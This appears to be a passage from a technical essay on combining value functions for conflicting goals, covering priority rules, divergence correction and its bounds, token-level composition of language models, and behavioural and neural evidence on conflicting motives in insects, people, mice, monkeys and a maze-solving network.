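When one aim is far more important than another, a designer may not want to trade them off. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition*, point out that weights can't guarantee that the more important aim comes first. Suppose avoiding an obstacle has 90% of the weight and reaching a goal has 10%. If a collision scores −1 and reaching the goal scores 20, driving through the obstacle to the goal has a weighted total of −0.9 + 2 = 1.1, so the robot will hit the obstacle.

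Their alternative is based on *null-space control*, a method in robotics that lets a second task use only the movements that don't disturb the first. The action indifference space, introduced earlier, does the same for Q-functions by limiting the second task to actions whose Q-values for the first task are within a margin of the best.

The restriction can leave the robot stuck. Suppose the goal is on the other side of a U-shaped obstacle whose opening faces the robot. The values for the second task, reaching the goal, were learned without obstacles, so they lead the robot straight into the U. Once it is inside, the restriction from the first task blocks it from going further, but moving forward still has the highest value for the second task, so the robot never turns back. This is optimism again, because the second task's values are based on a path that the first task rules out.

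In 2023, Rietz and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulation with a U-shaped obstacle. When they combined separately trained components without further learning, the robot never hit the obstacle but sometimes got trapped. They then retrained the goal component's values under the restriction, using only data recorded during its original training. The values inside the U fell, and the robot learned to go around the obstacle and did about as well as a standard path planner.

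Five other methods, including one that added soft Q-functions, all caused some collisions while learning to reach the goal. Several reached the goal faster by cutting through the obstacle. In another test, a simulated arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Summing the Q-functions sent the arm through the area, while the priority rule kept it out even before retraining. Rietz and colleagues note that the summing method was not designed to enforce priorities.

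Under a priority rule, the scale of the second task's rewards doesn't affect how well the first task is protected, but the designer still has to choose the margin on the scale of the first task's Q-function. Multiplying the first task's rewards by ten means the margin has to be ten times as large to permit the same actions. The robot can also lose as much first-task value as the margin allows at every step. If the margin applies to the first task's own optimal values and the discount is 0.9, these losses can add up to ten times the margin over a whole run.

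## Estimating the conflict and subtracting it

An action's true value under the combined reward lies between the GPI estimate, which is never too high, and the sum of the exact Q-functions, which is never too low. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues compared the two rules and found tasks on which both fail. They then worked out how much to subtract from the sum to get the true value.

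"Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction" starts with an 8 by 8 grid on which the agent moves diagonally, and a move into the edge leaves it where it is. The paper solves each task with entropy regularization, combines the tasks in pairs with equal weights, and measures how far each combination rule falls short of the best possible policy.

The first pair, going left and going right, was incompatible. The agent that used the sum committed to neither side and did badly, much like the vehicle. GPI did well because the best policy is to pick one side, and each component's policy already does that.

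The second pair, going left and going up, gave the opposite result. An agent can earn both rewards at once, and the sum led it to where it could do that, even from the far corner. GPI didn't consistently lead it there, because each policy GPI evaluates aims at only one of the two rewards.

Hunt and colleagues call the third pair "tricky". In the bottom left corner, each component has its own place where its reward is 1 and the other component's reward is 0. In the top right corner, a third place gives a reward of 0.75 for both. With equal weights, the combined reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 at either of the first two places and 0.75 at the third. The third place is therefore the best for the combined reward, although it isn't the best for either component alone. Both the sum and GPI did badly on this pair.

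So adding values can also make an agent miss a good compromise, as it did on the grid. Forbidding compromise actions would have kept the vehicle from taking a bad one, but it would also rule out the good one that the agent on the grid missed.

### Two doors

An invented example shows how both rules can miss the better room. An agent stands in a hall between two rooms. The left room has a red switch that gives a reward of 1 to the first component and a green switch that gives 1 to the second. The right room has a yellow switch that gives 0.75 to both, and the agent can also walk back out. Pressing any switch ends the run. The discount is 0.9 and the weights are equal.

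The first component's value for the left door is 0.9, because an agent following its policy would press the red switch one step later. If the agent went through the right door, it would then go back across the hall and press the red switch, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Pressing the yellow switch instead would be worth only 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The second component has the same values, with green in place of red.

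The average is therefore 0.9 for the left door and 0.729 for the right. The agent goes left, where it can press only one switch, and earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It could have earned 0.675 on the right.

GPI correctly values the left door at 0.45, but it values the right door at only 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.36, because both policies would leave that room without pressing the yellow switch. It therefore also goes left. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this restriction as one of three sources of error in methods that reuse a fixed set of policies. According to its analysis, some error is unavoidable unless one of the stored policies is optimal for the new reward.

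### Deriving the correction

Let the weights be w and 1 − w, let α be the temperature, and let Q̄ = wQ₁ + (1 − w)Q₂ be the weighted average of two soft Q-functions. The *divergence correction* C is the solution of

C(s, a) = −αγE[log Σ π₁(a′)^w π₂(a′)^(1−w) exp(−C(s′, a′)/α)]

where the sum runs over the next actions a′ and both policies are the ones for the next state s′. Hunt and colleagues proved that

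Q*(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − C(s, a)

where Q* is the optimal soft Q-function of the combined reward. The proof uses the same updates as the bound that Haarnoja and colleagues proved, starting from Q̄. Each update leaves Q̄ minus a correction, and the next correction is the right-hand side of the formula for C with the previous correction in place of C. The bound replaces the previous correction with its largest value. Keeping it as it is gives an equation, because the updates converge to Q* and the corrections therefore converge to C.

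The first update gives a correction proportional to the Rényi divergence between the two policies in the next state. Later updates add the policies' disagreements in states further ahead. The sum gives the most weight to actions that both policies make likely and that lead to little conflict. This weighting makes the correction smaller than the worst case, because the agent can steer away from conflict.

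With ordinary maxima in place of soft ones, the formula becomes

C(s, a) = γE[wV₁(s′) + (1 − w)V₂(s′) − max(Q̄(s′, a′) − C(s′, a′))]

For the two doors, it gives these results.

| Door | Average value | Correction | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Right | 0.729 | 0.054 | 0.675 |

The correction for the left door is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5), because each component assigns the room a value of 1, but no switch there is worth more than 0.5 on average. The corrected values equal what the agent can earn, and the agent now goes right.

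The small correction for the right door is harder to find. In the right-hand room, both components give the highest value to going straight back out, so the first update gives no correction. They conflict later, at the red and green switches, and that conflict takes two more updates to affect the right door. A designer who measured only the disagreement in the next state would miss it.

For the vehicle at a temperature of 0.1, the exact correction for going straight at distance 3 is about 0.29, compared with the limit of 0.39 from the earlier lemma. Subtracting this correction, and the corresponding one at distance 2, raises the vehicle's average reward from 0.65 to 0.93. Component L alone earns 0.98, so a little destructive interference remains. The correction recovers the best soft policy, which is slightly worse than the best policy. Averaging two rewards that the vehicle can't collect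 together halves the value of a swerve but leaves the temperature unchanged, so the corrected vehicle acts more randomly than L does.

### Learning the correction

On a small grid, a computer can calculate C by repeating the update for every state and action. For robots, Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate C from the state, the action and the weight w, so one network covers every weighting of a pair of components. They trained it on transitions already recorded while training the components. For each transition, they picked a random w, calculated the right-hand side of the formula with a slightly older copy of the network, and moved the network's output towards the result.

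The formula contains the components' policies but none of their rewards, so a designer can learn C even if nobody recorded the second component's reward while the first was training. GPI with successor features needs all the rewards together. So does the most obvious alternative, training a single Q-function on the combined reward with w as an extra input, which Hunt and colleagues used for comparison.

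When actions are continuous, the sum over actions becomes an integral, which has to be estimated. Hunt and colleagues estimated it from 200 sampled actions during training, and the trained agent sampled 1,000 actions each time it chose one. The product policy is a poor source of samples where the conflict is large, so the agent also sampled from each component's policy and uniformly from all possible actions.

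### From a moving point to a walking robot

Hunt and colleagues repeated the tricky task with four simulated bodies: a point moving on a plane, an arm with five joints, a jumping ball and a four-legged robot called an ant. The table shows whether each method, with equal weights, took the body to the place where the reward is 0.75 for both components.

| Body | Sum | GPI | Directly trained Q-function | Corrected sum |
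|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arm | Mostly not | Mostly not | Mostly | Mostly |
| Jumping ball | No | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Ant | No | Almost always | No | Almost always |

The correction's effect is clearest at this point, where both components' values and their sum favour moving down and to the left. But those actions lead to the corner where the components disagree, so the correction for them is large, and the corrected values favour moving up.

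The corrected sum was the only method that worked with all four bodies. Each method had only five training runs, and three for the ball, but the difference from the plain sum was large. GPI's results were less stable and depended noticeably on the temperature.

The arm and the ball didn't reach the third place often enough through ordinary exploration, so Hunt and colleagues trained extra policies to go there and added the resulting experience to the stored data. The agent didn't use these policies afterwards. Still, a network can't learn the correction for places it has no data about, and a good compromise may well be a place that neither component has any reason to visit.

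In another test, the ant had the two separate goals and no shared one. With the plain sum, it ended up between them, much like the vehicle. GPI and the corrected sum both did well, and the directly trained Q-function did slightly worse. Hunt and colleagues didn't test these bodies on two fully compatible tasks, where they expected the correction to be close to zero and easy to learn.

The temperature needed tuning for each body. When it was too low, the components often found only one solution and all the methods behaved alike. When it was too high, the policies were too random to do well.

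### A cheaper version and where it fails

Learning C for every weighting is more work than learning it for one. Hunt and colleagues therefore tried learning it only for equal weights and estimating the rest with

C at weight w ≈ 4w(1 − w) × C at equal weights

The formula multiplies the correction by 0.64 at weights of 80:20 and by 0.36 at 90:10. It would be correct if both policies were bell curves of the same width and the correction were the same for every action, but Hunt and colleagues say these assumptions aren't justified.

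Subtracting the estimated conflict can make the agent choose the wrong door. Suppose the first component has 80% of the weight. Pressing the red switch is now worth 0.8, so the left door is worth 0.72 and the right door is still worth 0.675. The agent should go left. But the approximate formula subtracts 0.64 × 0.45 = 0.288 from the left door's 0.9, which leaves 0.612, while the right door keeps about 0.694, so the agent goes right.

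In the experiments, the version that needs less computation did almost as well as the full one, except with the moving point. Hunt and colleagues fixed this by giving each action the higher of two values, the one corrected by this version and the GPI value. This is safe in principle because GPI never overvalues an action. It also works for the doors, where GPI values the left door at the correct 0.72. With this change, the version did well with the moving point too.

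### What the correction costs

Each pair of components needs its own correction, so ten components need 45, and these pairwise corrections don't give the correction for three components at once. Hunt and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for any number of components, but the network then needs all the weights as inputs, and they expected the correction to be harder to learn. They suggested that GPI may be more practical for large combinations.

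The theorem also assumes that the components' soft Q-functions are optimal and that C is exact. If the network underestimates C, the combined values remain somewhat too optimistic, and if it overestimates C for a good compromise action, the agent avoids that action. GPI's guarantee limits the loss when its value estimates are slightly wrong, but Hunt and colleagues give no such limit for a badly learned correction.

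A designer who has recorded all the rewards could also learn the combined Q-function directly, since it is the same function as Q̄ − C. But learning the correction C may be easier, as the ant results suggest, and Q̄ is already right wherever the components agree.

### Corrections for other combinations

A combined reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) extended the correction to any function f of the components' rewards, such as their minimum. The first guess is to apply f to the Q-functions too. They showed that

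Q* = f(Q₁, Q₂, …) + K

where K is itself the optimal soft Q-function of another task. In that task, the reward for each step is

κ = f(r₁, r₂, …) + γV_f(s′) − f(Q₁, Q₂, …)

Here V_f(s′) is the soft maximum of the first guess in the next state. The reward κ measures how far the guess is from satisfying its own Bellman equation. The new task also replaces the original reward for randomness with a penalty for departing from the policy that the guess produces. When f is a weighted average, K is −C.

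This makes the correction easier to use, because a designer can learn K with an existing program for soft Q-learning. In one test, an agent in a spiral maze earned a reward for reaching either the left wall or the bottom wall. K converged in far fewer updates than the combined Q-function did when learned from scratch. But the maze was small enough to store the values in a table, and the program was given the layout and rewards, so the test shows that learning K takes less computation, but not that it takes less experience. Either component's policy would also have solved the combined task alone, so there was little conflict to correct.

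The same paper shows how to correct a single Q-function after the reward or the environment changes, for example when a floor becomes slippery. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a related method, *residual Q-learning*, for a designer who has a policy but doesn't know its reward. The policy's log-probabilities replace the missing reward, and the agent learns only the difference between the new Q-function and a multiple of the old one. This would let a designer add an aim to a policy someone else trained, as long as that policy is close to optimal for a soft objective.

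#### Limits that need no learning

If learning a correction is impractical, a designer can still calculate how large it could be. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) proves such limits for ordinary and soft Q-functions, including when the component values are only approximate. For a weighted sum of ordinary Q-functions, the correction is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest expected disagreement after any one step.

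This limit can be very loose. The vehicle's largest disagreement one step ahead is 0.7, so the limit is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. But the sum overestimates the value of going straight by only 0.72, and the vehicle can't earn more than 1.

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, calculate upper and lower limits on every true value from any initial estimate, including a sum. They apply the Bellman equation to the estimate once and use the largest rise and the largest fall that this causes anywhere. For the two doors, the update lowers the left door from 0.9 to 0.45 and changes nothing else. The upper limits are then 0.45 for the left door and 0.729 for the right, which happen to rank the doors correctly. The lower limit for the right door is −3.32, which is useless because no switch gives a negative reward.

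The limits become more useful as an agent trains on the combined task. Adamczyk and colleagues clip any estimate that falls outside them and prove that learning still ends at the correct values. In continuous spaces, they can't check every state and action for the largest rise or fall, so they use the largest in a sample and lose the guarantee.

### Correcting combined language models

The token-by-token rule for language models has a similar correction. After multiplying the models' weighted probabilities, the decoder rescales them to add up to 1. The total before rescaling, Z = Σ π₁^w π₂^(1−w), is close to 1 where the models agree and close to 0 where they don't. Rescaling discards this information, so getting the product over whole answers requires multiplying each answer's probability by the values of Z at all its steps.

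In the earlier example of a closed road, Z is about 0.35 at the first token and 0.11 after "Go". If the decoder samples tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one, 85% of its answers begin with "Go" and 38% are "Go straight". Accounting for the low Z after "Go" reduces these shares to 39% and 17%.

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) makes this correction without training anything. The system writes several complete answers token by token, then goes through them in order, keeping one as its current choice. It always switches to the next answer if the token-by-token rule has underrated that answer by more than the current one. Otherwise, it switches with a probability that falls as the difference grows. In the road example, it would always switch from "Go straight" to "Left" but switch back only 11% of the time. The drawback is that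 the system must write many answers to deliver one.

The correction can also be learned. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), a trained router selects one model for each token and adds its own scores to that model's scores. This is closer to arbitration than to a sum because the router selects only one model, but the router's scores can favour a token that the selected model ranks low.

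It isn't clear how often language models need this correction. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines models token by token and accepts the error, and for image generators it drops the corresponding correction term. When the new reward was a weighted sum of the old ones, the combined models still recovered most of the improvement that direct training gave. In one test, the two rewards were for calling software tools correctly and for keeping the reasoning short. Each separate model matched the directly trained one on at most one of these, while the combination came close on both. The models were small. A short chain of reasoning can also still end in a correct call, so the test resembles the grid's compatible pair more than its tricky one.

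## Animals, people and trained networks with conflicting motivations

Someone who studies an animal, a person or a network that learned everything in one training run usually has to infer from behaviour whether there are several motives and how they combine, because they can't inspect each motive separately, as a designer who adds two value functions can. An agent with two conflicting motives might average them, commit to one, switch between them, or do something that neither motive would produce alone.

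### Heading between two targets

Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, put 60 flies and 156 locusts in a virtual white landscape with two or three identical black pillars, which both species tend to approach. With two pillars, most insects first headed between them. As an insect got closer, the angle between the pillars from its position grew. When the angle reached about 110 degrees for flies or 90 degrees for locusts, the insect turned towards one pillar, apparently at random. About 30% of the insects went straight to one pillar.

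Flies can distinguish objects about 8 degrees apart and locusts about 2 degrees, so they weren't mistaking two pillars for one. Sridhar and colleagues also looked for signs that the insects were aiming at one pillar and then the other, and found none.

Young zebrafish did much the same when they followed virtual fish that swam side by side. The real fish swam between two virtual fish that were close together, but followed just one when they were further apart. In another test with 50 zebrafish, the middle of three virtual fish swam 3 cm from one neighbour and 9 cm from the other. The real fish treated the close pair as a single target and spent about as much time behind the pair as near the third fish.

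Sridhar and colleagues explain this with a model in which groups of neurons each pull towards one target. Two groups support or inhibit each other with a strength of

cos(π(θ/π)^ν)

where θ is the angle between their targets in radians and ν describes how the neurons are tuned. The strength is positive for small angles and becomes negative above 180 × 0.5^(1/ν) degrees, which is 90 degrees when ν is 1 and 45 degrees when ν is 0.5. Once the groups inhibit each other, activity for one target suppresses activity for the other, and the animal commits. The exact turning point also depends on where the animal started.

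A plain sum could reproduce only part of this behaviour. If each pillar contributed a very wide bell curve, the sum would peak in the middle at first and at the two pillars later, as with the steering curves earlier. But the two later peaks would always be equally high, so nothing would keep the insect to its choice.

The tests with three pillars separate the explanations better. In a sum of three equal curves, the middle pillar always scores highest because both neighbours add to it. But the insects first ruled out one of the outer pillars, headed between the remaining two, and then chose one of those. Sridhar and colleagues say that models that only add up directions can't produce this behaviour, although such models might if they included feedback that strengthened a choice once it was under way.

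An animal may choose its target before it starts to turn. In *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons*, pigeons also flew forwards before turning towards one of two gaps, and their flight paths had a similar shape to those of the insects. But a bird that steers by how a gap moves across its field of view has to be flying before it can steer, and it takes time to react, so it may have chosen a gap well before it turned. The fish results may also have another explanation. *Selective decision-making and collective behavior of fish* reproduces some of their key features with a model of visual attention, in which the follower moves back and forth between the fish ahead.

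These animals were also choosing between identical targets, so they probably had one motive and two ways to satisfy it. The experiments show how an animal might settle a conflict between directions, but not how it would weigh food against safety.

### Reaching for an uncertain target

People who have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct often aim between them at first. A common explanation is that the brain prepares a movement to each target and averages the two, much as older robot controllers averaged commands. But aiming between the targets can also be a sensible plan, because it leaves only a small correction to make in either direction. In that case it is more like Jill's choice of drug A than like a robot driving at an obstacle.

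Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, set up a task for which the two explanations predict opposite forces. Participants held a robotic handle and made 20 cm reaches. The robot pushed the hand sideways in one direction when they reached for a left or right target, and in the other direction when they reached for a central target, and they learned to counter each push. In some later trials, the left and right targets both appeared, and one disappeared after the hand had moved 3 cm. If people average the two plans, they should start with the force they learned for the left and right targets, but if they plan a middle path, they should start with the force they learned for the central target.

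The 16 participants scored 0.77 for the part of the reach before one target disappeared, on a scale where −1 is the averaged force and +1 is the force for a middle path. The score rose to 1.0 after Alhussein and Smith accounted for variation in reach direction.

In a second experiment, a virtual obstacle stood halfway to one of the targets. It stuck out towards the middle, so people reaching for that target alone went round the outside. Averaging this outward path with a straight reach to the other target would bring the middle path closer to the obstacle. The 26 participants instead shifted the middle path away from the obstacle by 2.7 degrees on average. The mean squared error was about 4 square degrees for the model of good planning and about 164 for the averaging model.

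The model of good planning also takes an average. Its direction is halfway between the best direction for speed, which is straight up the middle, and the best direction for avoiding the obstacle, which leaves a safe margin around it. Adding two equally steep quadratics would give the same direction. So the experiment is evidence against averaging plans for different targets, but it supports a compromise between speed and safety. When Alhussein and Smith fitted the weights to the data, the weight on speed was 66% in one version of the experiment and 46% in another.

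Other tests mostly support the same conclusion. In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, Wong and Haith (2017) found that people made middle movements only at speeds slow enough for such movements to improve performance. Alhussein and Smith reply that people may deliberately guess a target at high speeds, so this result is weak evidence about how they plan middle movements when they do make them. In *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success*, direct reaches depended mainly on which target was more likely, while middle reaches depended more on the reward. If middle reaches were averages of direct plans, they should have the same biases as those plans.

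In *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization* (2017), Nashed, Diamond and colleagues used an object that people had to grip hard when they reached to either side but only lightly when they reached straight ahead. Averaging two sideways plans should therefore produce a hard grip. Alhussein and Smith consider this test hard to interpret, because grip force depends more on how much a load varies than on its average. *Deciding While Acting* reports results that fit both explanations.

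The brain recordings are also open to interpretation. Earlier studies of monkeys found activity for both targets before a movement, but they recorded only a few neurons at a time and pooled many trials. The same pattern would appear if the monkey planned for one target on some trials and the other on the rest. Alhussein and Smith cite a later study that recorded 100 to 160 neurons at once in one planning area and found a plan for only one target on each trial.

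### Hungry and thirsty mice

A mouse that is both hungry and thirsty has two needs it can't satisfy at once, unlike the insects and the reaching participants. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested 15 such mice in what they call "Buridan's assay", after the donkey. Each mouse chose between two equally close spouts, one with liquid food and one with water. An odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it got. The mice did this hundreds of times per session until they were full.

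The mice chose the same spout many times in a row and then suddenly switched. They didn't get stuck like the donkey, satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, or alternate regularly as each need became the stronger one. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. The run lengths fit a constant 6% chance of switching after each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices.

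To see whether an additive model can explain this, suppose the values for hunger and thirst add up, and the mouse chooses at random with probabilities proportional to exp(value). Then the log-odds add up too. Suppose a mouse that is only hungry chooses food 95% of the time, and a mouse that is only thirsty chooses water 95% of the time. Their log-odds for food are 2.9 and −2.9, which sum to 0, so a mouse with both needs should choose each spout half the time.

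This gets the proportions roughly right, since the mice became steadily more likely to choose water as their thirst grew relative to their hunger. But if each choice were an independent coin flip, the average run of the same choice would last 2 choices, not 16. Someone who had studied hunger and thirst separately could therefore have predicted how often the mice would drink, but not the order in which they would eat and drink.

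The missing information seems to be a lasting state in the brain. Richman and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons at once and could predict a mouse's next choice from activity in the second before the odour. About 20% of the neurons carried some information about the choice. The researchers also used light to activate thirst neurons for 10 seconds in mice that were only hungry. This made the mice more likely to switch to water, though not every time. When they did switch, they kept choosing water for at least 10 seconds after the light went off.

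Persistence makes sense when food and water are far apart, because an animal that keeps changing direction wastes time walking. Here the spouts were next to each other and switching took almost no time or effort, so the mice may have been using a habit that is more useful elsewhere. The experiment can't show whether mice would accept a compromise, because there was no third spout with a little of both.

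### Monkeys playing Pac-Man

In *Monkey plays Pac-Man with compositional strategies and hierarchical decision-making* (2022), Yang, Lin and colleagues trained two monkeys to play Pac-Man for fruit juice. The maze had two ghosts to avoid and a few special pellets that made the ghosts harmless and edible for 14 seconds. Yang and colleagues described the monkeys' play with six simple strategies, such as collecting nearby pellets, heading for the richest part of the maze, avoiding a particular ghost or chasing an edible one.

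Their model adds the six strategies' scores for each direction, using weights that can change during the game. It correctly predicted about 90% of the monkeys' moves, compared with 81% and 83% for a version with fixed weights. The model allows any mixture of strategies, but the best fit usually gave nearly all the weight to one, so the monkeys mostly acted on one strategy at a time. The average weights of the top three strategies were 0.91, 0.27 and 0.09.

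Two things may exaggerate this. Yang and colleagues fitted the weights separately to short stretches of play, which makes high accuracy easier to get. The strategies also often lead to the same move. If there are pellets both nearby and further along the same corridor, a move that way doesn't show which strategy produced it.

The monkeys' gaze and pupil size provide independent evidence. The monkeys looked at the ghosts most often when the model classified them as chasing ghosts, and they rarely looked at the special pellets unless it classified them as heading for one. Their pupils widened briefly around the times when the strategy assigned by the model changed. Two monkeys are a small sample, but these measurements make it less likely that the dominant strategy is just a product of the fitting.

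The result also contrasts with Tyrrell's simulated animals, which did better when they combined the preferences of several needs. The monkeys may have given up some juice to have fewer things to keep track of. Yang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but they didn't measure how much juice a monkey would have got by combining strategies.

### Third actions

The monkeys sometimes steered Pac-Man into a dangerous ghost. In this version of the game, being caught only led to a short time-out, after which Pac-Man returned to his starting position. The monkeys tended to steer into ghosts when the remaining pellets were far away, and the restart brought Pac-Man much closer to them. They also looked at the ghosts and pellets more often before these deliberate deaths than before failed escapes. An observer who didn't know about the restart might have mistaken this shortcut for destructive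 interference between wanting pellets and wanting to avoid ghosts.

Researchers have long noticed that conflicting motives can make an animal act in ways that neither motive would alone. *Toward an architecture of attachment disorganization* describes several kinds of conflict behaviour that the ethologist Robert Hinde distinguished. In one kind, the animal acts on its motives in turn. A male chaffinch attracted to a female but also afraid of her may hold back his fear while mating and then flee, giving the call he gives when a hawk flies over. Hinde called another kind "compromise behaviour". For example, a Canada goose usually attacks when aggressive and flees when afraid, but threatens when it is both.

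An additive model can explain the threat if threatening scores nearly as high as attacking under aggression and nearly as high as fleeing under fear. But a researcher who studied geese with only one of these motives active would see them attack or flee whether threatening was a close second or a distant one, and so couldn't predict what they would do when both were active.

Other responses, called *displacement activities*, seem unrelated to either motive. Examples include scratching, yawning or licking the lips for no obvious reason, and researchers often treat them as signs of motivational conflict. Adding value functions can produce these too. Suppose attacking scores 1 for aggression and −1 for fear, fleeing scores the reverse, and scratching scores 0.1 for a slight itch. The two strong motives cancel out, so attacking and fleeing both total 0 and the animal scratches. This isn't a compromise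 action, because scratching is the highest-scoring action for one of the motives, the itch.

Scratching might still help the animal deal with the threat. *Appeasement function of displacement behaviours?* notes that macaques are less likely to attack others that show displacement behaviours, so the behaviours may have evolved into signals.

#### Why a middle action doesn't prove two motives

An agent that acts on a summed value S makes the same choices as an agent with a single value function equal to S. Observing an agent's choices under one set of conditions therefore isn't enough to tell how many motives it has. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed three separate modules when they modelled people walking.

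Changing one motive at a time, for example by making an animal thirstier, helps test whether it has separate values. But a single learner can also respond to thirst if its level of thirst is one of the inputs. A stronger test uses a combination that the agent has never experienced. The rats from the first section faced such a test the first time they needed salt, and their choice of the salt lever is good evidence for separate values.

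### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people come to have values. They describe a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. When something is rewarding, the brain reinforces the computations that led to it. A small child who has enjoyed juice a few times develops a "juice shard", which becomes active when juice is nearby and favours plans of the kind that led to juice before. Several shards can be active at once, and Turner and Pope picture them as bidding for and against plans.

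Shard theory doesn't specify how shards' bids combine, although the word "bidding" may suggest that they are added up. Adding Q-functions is one possible model. It assumes that every shard scores every available action, that each score is a forecast of discounted reward, and that the agent takes the action with the highest total. A shard could be much simpler. If the juice shard is only a learned tendency to reach for juice, it makes no forecast that could be too optimistic about what will control the agent later. The vehicle's mistake and the attractors are therefore problems for this model, and shard theory could be true even if no brain or network fits it.

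Context would also change the sum. In place of fixed weights, we would need weights that depend on the state:

S(s, a) = w₁(s)Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙ(s)Qₙ(s, a)

Weights that depend on context could prevent some conflicts. The vehicle from the first section swerves immediately if one of its components has more than 72% of the weight. If the component for passing on the right had little weight whenever the vehicle was slightly left of centre, the two components would rarely conflict. But such weights can also make an agent inconsistent. Someone heading to the library may pass a café and stop for a coffee they didn't want when they left home, and a forecast that they would keep heading to the library would then be wrong.

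Shard theory leaves so much open that it's hard to say what would count against it. An agent could have shards whether it averages conflicting motivations, commits to one or alternates between them. To be testable, the theory would need an exact definition of a shard and a rule for how shards combine.

### A mouse that goes for cheese or the corner

Turner and other researchers looked for competing goals inside a small neural network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse often headed for the corner anyway.

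In 2023, Turner, Ulisse Mini and others studied mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. It was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was close to the fork.

This alone doesn't show that the network has two goals, because a single rule such as "go to the cheese if it is near, otherwise go to the top right" would produce much the same behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the network's internal activity while it was running. They found 11 channels, or groups of units, that tracked where the cheese was. Changing the activity in these channels sometimes sent the mouse to a different place. In another test, they measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity and subtracted that change. The mouse then behaved much as if there were no cheese, and it could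 still head for the corner.

This resembles activating the thirst neurons in hungry mice. In both cases, researchers changed one influence directly and the rest of the behaviour stayed largely intact. This is decent evidence that the pulls of the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate inside the network, as shard theory would predict. However, the control was only partial, and the network stored information about the cheese in several places, so "the cheese goal" isn't a single component that researchers could move into another agent.

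There is less evidence about how the two influences combine. Nobody showed that the network computes a Q-function for the cheese and another for the corner, or that it adds them. The mouse also couldn't average the two directions at a fork, because a wall separates the corridors, so we can't infer from its choices whether it would have walked between two goals in an open room.

### Separate learners for separate needs

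The advantage that Dulberg and colleagues found for adding separate value functions wasn't due to extra information or a larger network. Both the single learner and the agent with a learner for each need received the levels of all four needs and a view of the nearby grid squares. The two designs also had about the same total number of adjustable parameters.

Dulberg and colleagues varied the period over which the agents gradually reduced their random exploration, from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better when this period was longer, but the separate learners matched the best single learners even when it lasted one step. The researchers also chose the discount of 0.5 because it suited the single learner best, so in that respect the comparison favoured the single learner, which still performed worse.

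The rewards weren't equivalent, however. Each separate learner's reward depended on the square of how far its need was from the ideal level, so the four learners together were reducing the sum of the squares. The single learner was reducing the square root of the sum of the fourth powers. If one need is 4 units off and the rest are perfect, both formulas give 16. If all four needs are 2 units off, the sum of squares is still 16, but the single learner's formula gives √64 = 8. The single learner's reward therefore favoured many small deficits over one large one. Dulberg and colleagues judged both agents by the total number of units off, which is 4 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the single learner's reward favoured the state with the worse score.

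The difference is even larger in their test of robustness, where they fixed one need at a level of 20 halfway through training. The ideal level was 5, so this need was permanently 15 units off. Suppose the agent then improves another need from 2 units off to 1, with the remaining two at their ideal levels. The learner for that need gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, as before. The single learner's reward is

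√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.03

which is about 90 times smaller than the 3 it would have got if the fixed need had been at its ideal level. The single learner lost control of its remaining needs in this test, and the weaker reward may be a large part of the reason. A fairer test would give the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* tested the same idea in more environments, some of which changed over time. It attributes the advantage to better exploration and more efficient representations of the environment. Both are benefits during learning, so they don't conflict with the vehicle example, where the values are already exact and the problem is how to act on them.

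### Influences that train together

The vehicle's components learned separately, and neither learned from the behaviour that resulted when they were added. Influences inside a single network do learn from the behaviour they produce together, so if a harmful combination receives less reward, training should weaken whatever led to it.

To see how this works, suppose a policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(z₁(a) + z₂(a)), where z₁ and z₂ are the scores from two influences. Let R(a) be the reward to expect after action a, and let J be the average reward under the policy. The effect of a small change in either influence's score is

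∂J/∂zᵢ(a) = π(a)(R(a) − J)

If an action earns less than average, training lowers both influences' scores for it, even if there was a separate good reason for each score to be high.

Suppose the vehicle at distance 3 starts with its old scores, so that going straight has a total of 1.44 and each swerve has a total of 1. If we hold its later behaviour fixed, going straight earns 0.405 and a swerve earns 1. One training step changes each score by the amount in the formula, which makes the three totals almost equal at about 1.15. After a second step, going straight has a total of 0.88 and each swerve has 1.28, so the swerves now have the highest totals.

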